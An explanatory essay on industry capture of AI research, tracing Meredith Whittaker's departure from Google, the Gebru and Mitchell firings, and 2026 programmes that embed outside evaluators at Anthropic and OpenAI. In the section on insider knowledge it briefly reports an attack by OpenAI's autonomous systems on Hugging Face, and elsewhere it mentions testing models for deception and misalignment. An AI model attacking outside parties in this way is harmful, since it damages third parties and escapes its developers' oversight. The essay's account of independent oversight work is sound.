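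A civil rights claim would have avoided this problem. Federal law separately prohibits retaliation against people who oppose sex discrimination, including sexual harassment, and it protects supervisors too. Whittaker could have argued that the walkout was such opposition, but she would have had to prove that Google would not have changed her job without it. The council protest would have helped such a claim less.

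### The labor board charge

On the day of the April letter, someone filed a charge with the NLRB in New York accusing Google of retaliation over concerted activity. Eidelson and Bergen (2019), in *Google Accused of Retaliating Against Staff in New Labor Case*, reported that it was unclear who had filed it. The NLRB's docket page, *Google, LLC* (2019), lists only an "individual" represented by a New York law firm. Despite the matching date, someone other than Whittaker or Stapleton could have filed the charge, because Google had many other employees in New York and the letter said that other organizers had also suffered retaliation.

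The board approved a request to withdraw the charge on 13 December 2019, so it never ruled on it. People withdraw charges because they have settled, because investigators have told them the evidence is weak, or because they no longer want to fight. The docket gives no reason. (Another individual's charge against Google, filed in Washington state on 1 April, also ended in a withdrawal, in May.)

A later case at Google went further than the New York charge, which did not lead to a complaint. In November 2019 the company fired four employees who had taken part in organizing and protests, some of them about its work with US Customs and Border Protection, according to Brightmine's *NLRB Files Complaint Against Google for Illegally Spying On, Firing Employees*. The board investigated and in December 2020 issued a complaint, which is an accusation and not a verdict, alleging that Google had interfered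 with its employees' rights. Google replied that the employees had seriously violated its policies, according to WVTF's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize* (2020).

### Her resignation

On 1 May 2019, employees held a sit-in over the alleged retaliation. Whittaker stayed at Google until Monday, 15 July, when Lu wrote on Twitter that her experience was a bad sign for how AI institutions would respond to criticism.

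Whittaker told CNN Business that she had experienced a "constructive discharge," a legal term for a resignation that counts as a firing because the employer has made the job intolerable. The standard is hard to meet, and Google would have pointed out that it had offered her another role, which it did not consider a demotion. No court or labor board ruled on her claim. In a farewell note published on 16 July and quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Former member of Google’s disbanded AI ethics team leaves the company*, she wrote of her work on accountable technology: "It's clear Google isn't a place where I can continue this work."

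## Whether research on AI companies can depend on them

In her farewell note, Whittaker also explained why she had lost faith in changing Google from the inside. The walkout organizers' shared account, GoogleWalkout, published the full text as *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*. She wrote that she had tried to offer Google evidence and ideas for structural change, but came to see her place "at the table" as "more about the appearance of an inclusive debate" than about dealing with the company's problems. She said she had responded by co-founding AI Now, where researchers could study AI's social effects and report to the public, and by turning to labor organizing, because "centralized power rarely concedes without collective action."

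AI Now predates the Maven protest, and by Whittaker's own account Google supported her work there until she began to organize. It would therefore be odd if she had started AI Now to protest Google's refusal to listen. She may have been disappointed with Google earlier than her public statements suggest, or the quarrel of 2019 may have changed how she remembered a friendlier beginning.

Google sells AI tools to other businesses through its cloud division, and Whittaker wrote in an endnote that the consequences are "largely obscure to Googlers" as well as to the people most affected. An employee who knows a lot about how Google builds a system may therefore know very little about what its customers do with it.

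### The theory of industry capture

Whittaker turned these complaints into a general argument about industry capture in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), an essay in a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Industry capture occurs when companies shape a research field's questions and findings because they supply its money, data, computing power or jobs.

Whittaker argued that the celebrated AI advances of the 2010s came from data and computing power that a few large companies controlled, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. If that is right, academics who want to study the most advanced systems need something that only those companies can give them. They can get it by accepting a grant or donated computing time, or by taking a part-time job at one of the companies. This can steer research without anyone forbidding a topic, because professors notice which proposals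 attract resources and their students notice which subjects lead to well-paid work.

Whittaker compared the industry's influence over AI research to the US military's earlier influence over research. She thought it put critics of the industry, inside and outside universities, in a "treacherous position," and that the public would lose knowledge about the harms of AI just when it most needed that knowledge.

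Her history is too sweeping, because the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, was a real scientific advance. But Google researchers introduced it in 2017, so the example does little to weaken her conclusion that the field depends on a few companies.

A bigger difficulty is that almost any behavior by a company can seem to confirm the theory. Google's payments to a critic can be read as buying the appearance of debate, and ending them as silencing her. A fairer test is whether the research changed with the money. AI Now's criticism of Google became harsher while Whittaker was still on Google's payroll, which counts against the idea that a salary buys silence. It doesn't rule out subtler effects, because the researchers most affected by capture would be those who never started a critical project, and they are hard to count. *Capital and CHI* (2025), which applies a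 similar idea to research on how people use computers, is also mainly theoretical and does not try to measure the effect.

### What insiders can learn

The case for working inside AI companies is that outsiders cannot see enough. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, applied this argument to AI safety in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It pointed out that outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company is already using the model internally. Apollo's example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

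Project Maven supports the same argument, since Google employees heard about the contract before the public did. A professor outside the company with the same objections would have had to wait for a leak to learn of it.

But Whittaker influenced Maven through organizing, and inside knowledge is much harder to find in her research. AI Now's reports on Google relied on news stories, court cases, government audits and published diversity figures, all of which an outsider could have collected. Her job at Google may still have helped her choose good questions and judge which news stories to believe.

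Her job at Google also made people more willing to listen to her criticism, because a Google employee was harder to dismiss as ignorant of the technology. She testified to a congressional committee about the social effects of AI shortly before she left the company.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google parted with two more critical researchers within two years of Whittaker's resignation. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division, which studied the harms of AI. In 2020 they wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from internet text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

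Gebru replied that she would agree on a date to leave unless Google told her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. Google ended her employment immediately, in early December 2020, and said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of AI who had approved Whittaker's transfer in 2019, gave Google's reasons. He said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticized its diversity efforts to colleagues, and said the email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

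Mitchell lost access to her account in January 2021, and Google fired her on 19 February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. News reports said she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, which is compatible with the company's account.

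These jobs differed from Whittaker's because Google employed Gebru and Mitchell to do this research, and its managers reviewed their papers before publication. AI Now, an institute at a university, published its reports itself, and there is no public evidence that Google had a right to approve them. Google could take away the paid time Whittaker spent on the reports, but AI Now would still exist.

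Gebru's paper was still published, for a similar reason. Bender did not work for Google, so the company could not make her withdraw it. The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it and Mitchell's thinly disguised as "Shmargaret Shmitchell."

The Gebru case is better evidence of industry capture than Whittaker's, because the dispute was about a particular paper and what it left out. Dean's criticism might have been fair, but authors who miss relevant work can usually add it, and a conference has its own reviewers to catch such gaps. That December, Reuters also reported that Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers.

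Google later moved to double the size of its AI ethics team. Whittaker called this "a very desperate kind of cover-your-ass move" in a comment reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *What on earth are they doing*. A larger team could study more problems, but Google's managers would still have to approve its papers.

### AI Now without Google

After Whittaker left Google, AI Now's remaining tie to a large technology company was Crawford, who kept her post at Microsoft. In its December 2019 report, AI Now called for a ban on making important decisions about people with software that is supposed to detect emotions. It also repeated the demand that technology workers have the right to know what they are building.

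In November 2021 Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, appointed Whittaker as a senior adviser on AI. Two AI Now colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, also became advisers. The commission enforces US competition and consumer protection law, and Google is one of the companies it regulates, so Whittaker could hardly have taken the job while working there. She left the commission for the Signal Foundation in 2022. Kak and West went on to lead AI Now, which is no longer part of NYU.

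AI Now avoids pressure from corporate donors by refusing their money. It still needs funding, and foundations have preferences too. Some, such as Luminate, owe their wealth to technology. But a foundation that dislikes a report on Google usually has less to lose from it than Google does.

The institute has since concentrated on the market power of AI companies. In its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, it argued that the largest firms' control of cloud computing, data and distribution lets them benefit whichever AI products succeed. That September, a federal judge who had earlier ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The order addresses control of data, one source of the power AI Now had criticized, but it was meant to help rival companies, and independent researchers would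 still have to negotiate for access.

AI Now's view of Google seems to have changed little after 2019. Its 2018 report had already criticized the concentration of AI in a few companies, and Whittaker referred readers to that report in her farewell note. Leaving Google mainly gave her more ways to act on her conclusions, such as advising a regulator. She may also have been freer to write about Google, but without drafts from before July 2019 nobody can tell what she had left out.

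### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two AI companies began to let outside researchers work in their offices without hiring them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company laptops, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

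METR employs its own researchers, so no manager at Anthropic can tell them that their work no longer suits the department. This solves the problem that ended Whittaker's arrangement.

Under an older agreement, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under that agreement, and Anthropic removed nothing from it. Under the October terms, Anthropic gave up the veto but kept the right to redact information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models.

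A company can withhold much of the evidence behind a report even if it has no veto over the conclusions. METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this report, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence.

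A British parliamentary committee then asked about the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide it because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as AI Now's readers had to trust that Whittaker was not holding back what she knew about Google. METR's readers are better off in one respect, because METR told them that evidence was missing.

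OpenAI's program is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and have the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its conditions in more detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant more access if they request it. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety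 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may therefore learn of a problem with an internal model without the public hearing of it, even though Apollo had argued that some of the worst risks might arise from internal use.

| Researchers | Employer | Company's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whittaker at AI Now, 2017–2019 | Google and NYU | No known right to block reports |
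| Gebru and Mitchell | Google | Approval by managers |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | No veto under the October terms, but redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's pledge.

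Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

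Whittaker had that kind of contact with colleagues every day, which was how she came to organize them. The new evaluators have safer salaries but depend on the companies for access. A company that dislikes their findings can offer less access next time, without having to fire anyone. Transluce, for example, hopes to return to OpenAI for a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two have not yet settled the terms.

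The companies also help decide what the evaluators examine. The projects announced so far concern the behavior of AI models, the companies' safeguards and the speed of their research. Someone who wanted to study a military contract or a pay gap, as AI Now did, would still have to work from outside the company or get a job there.
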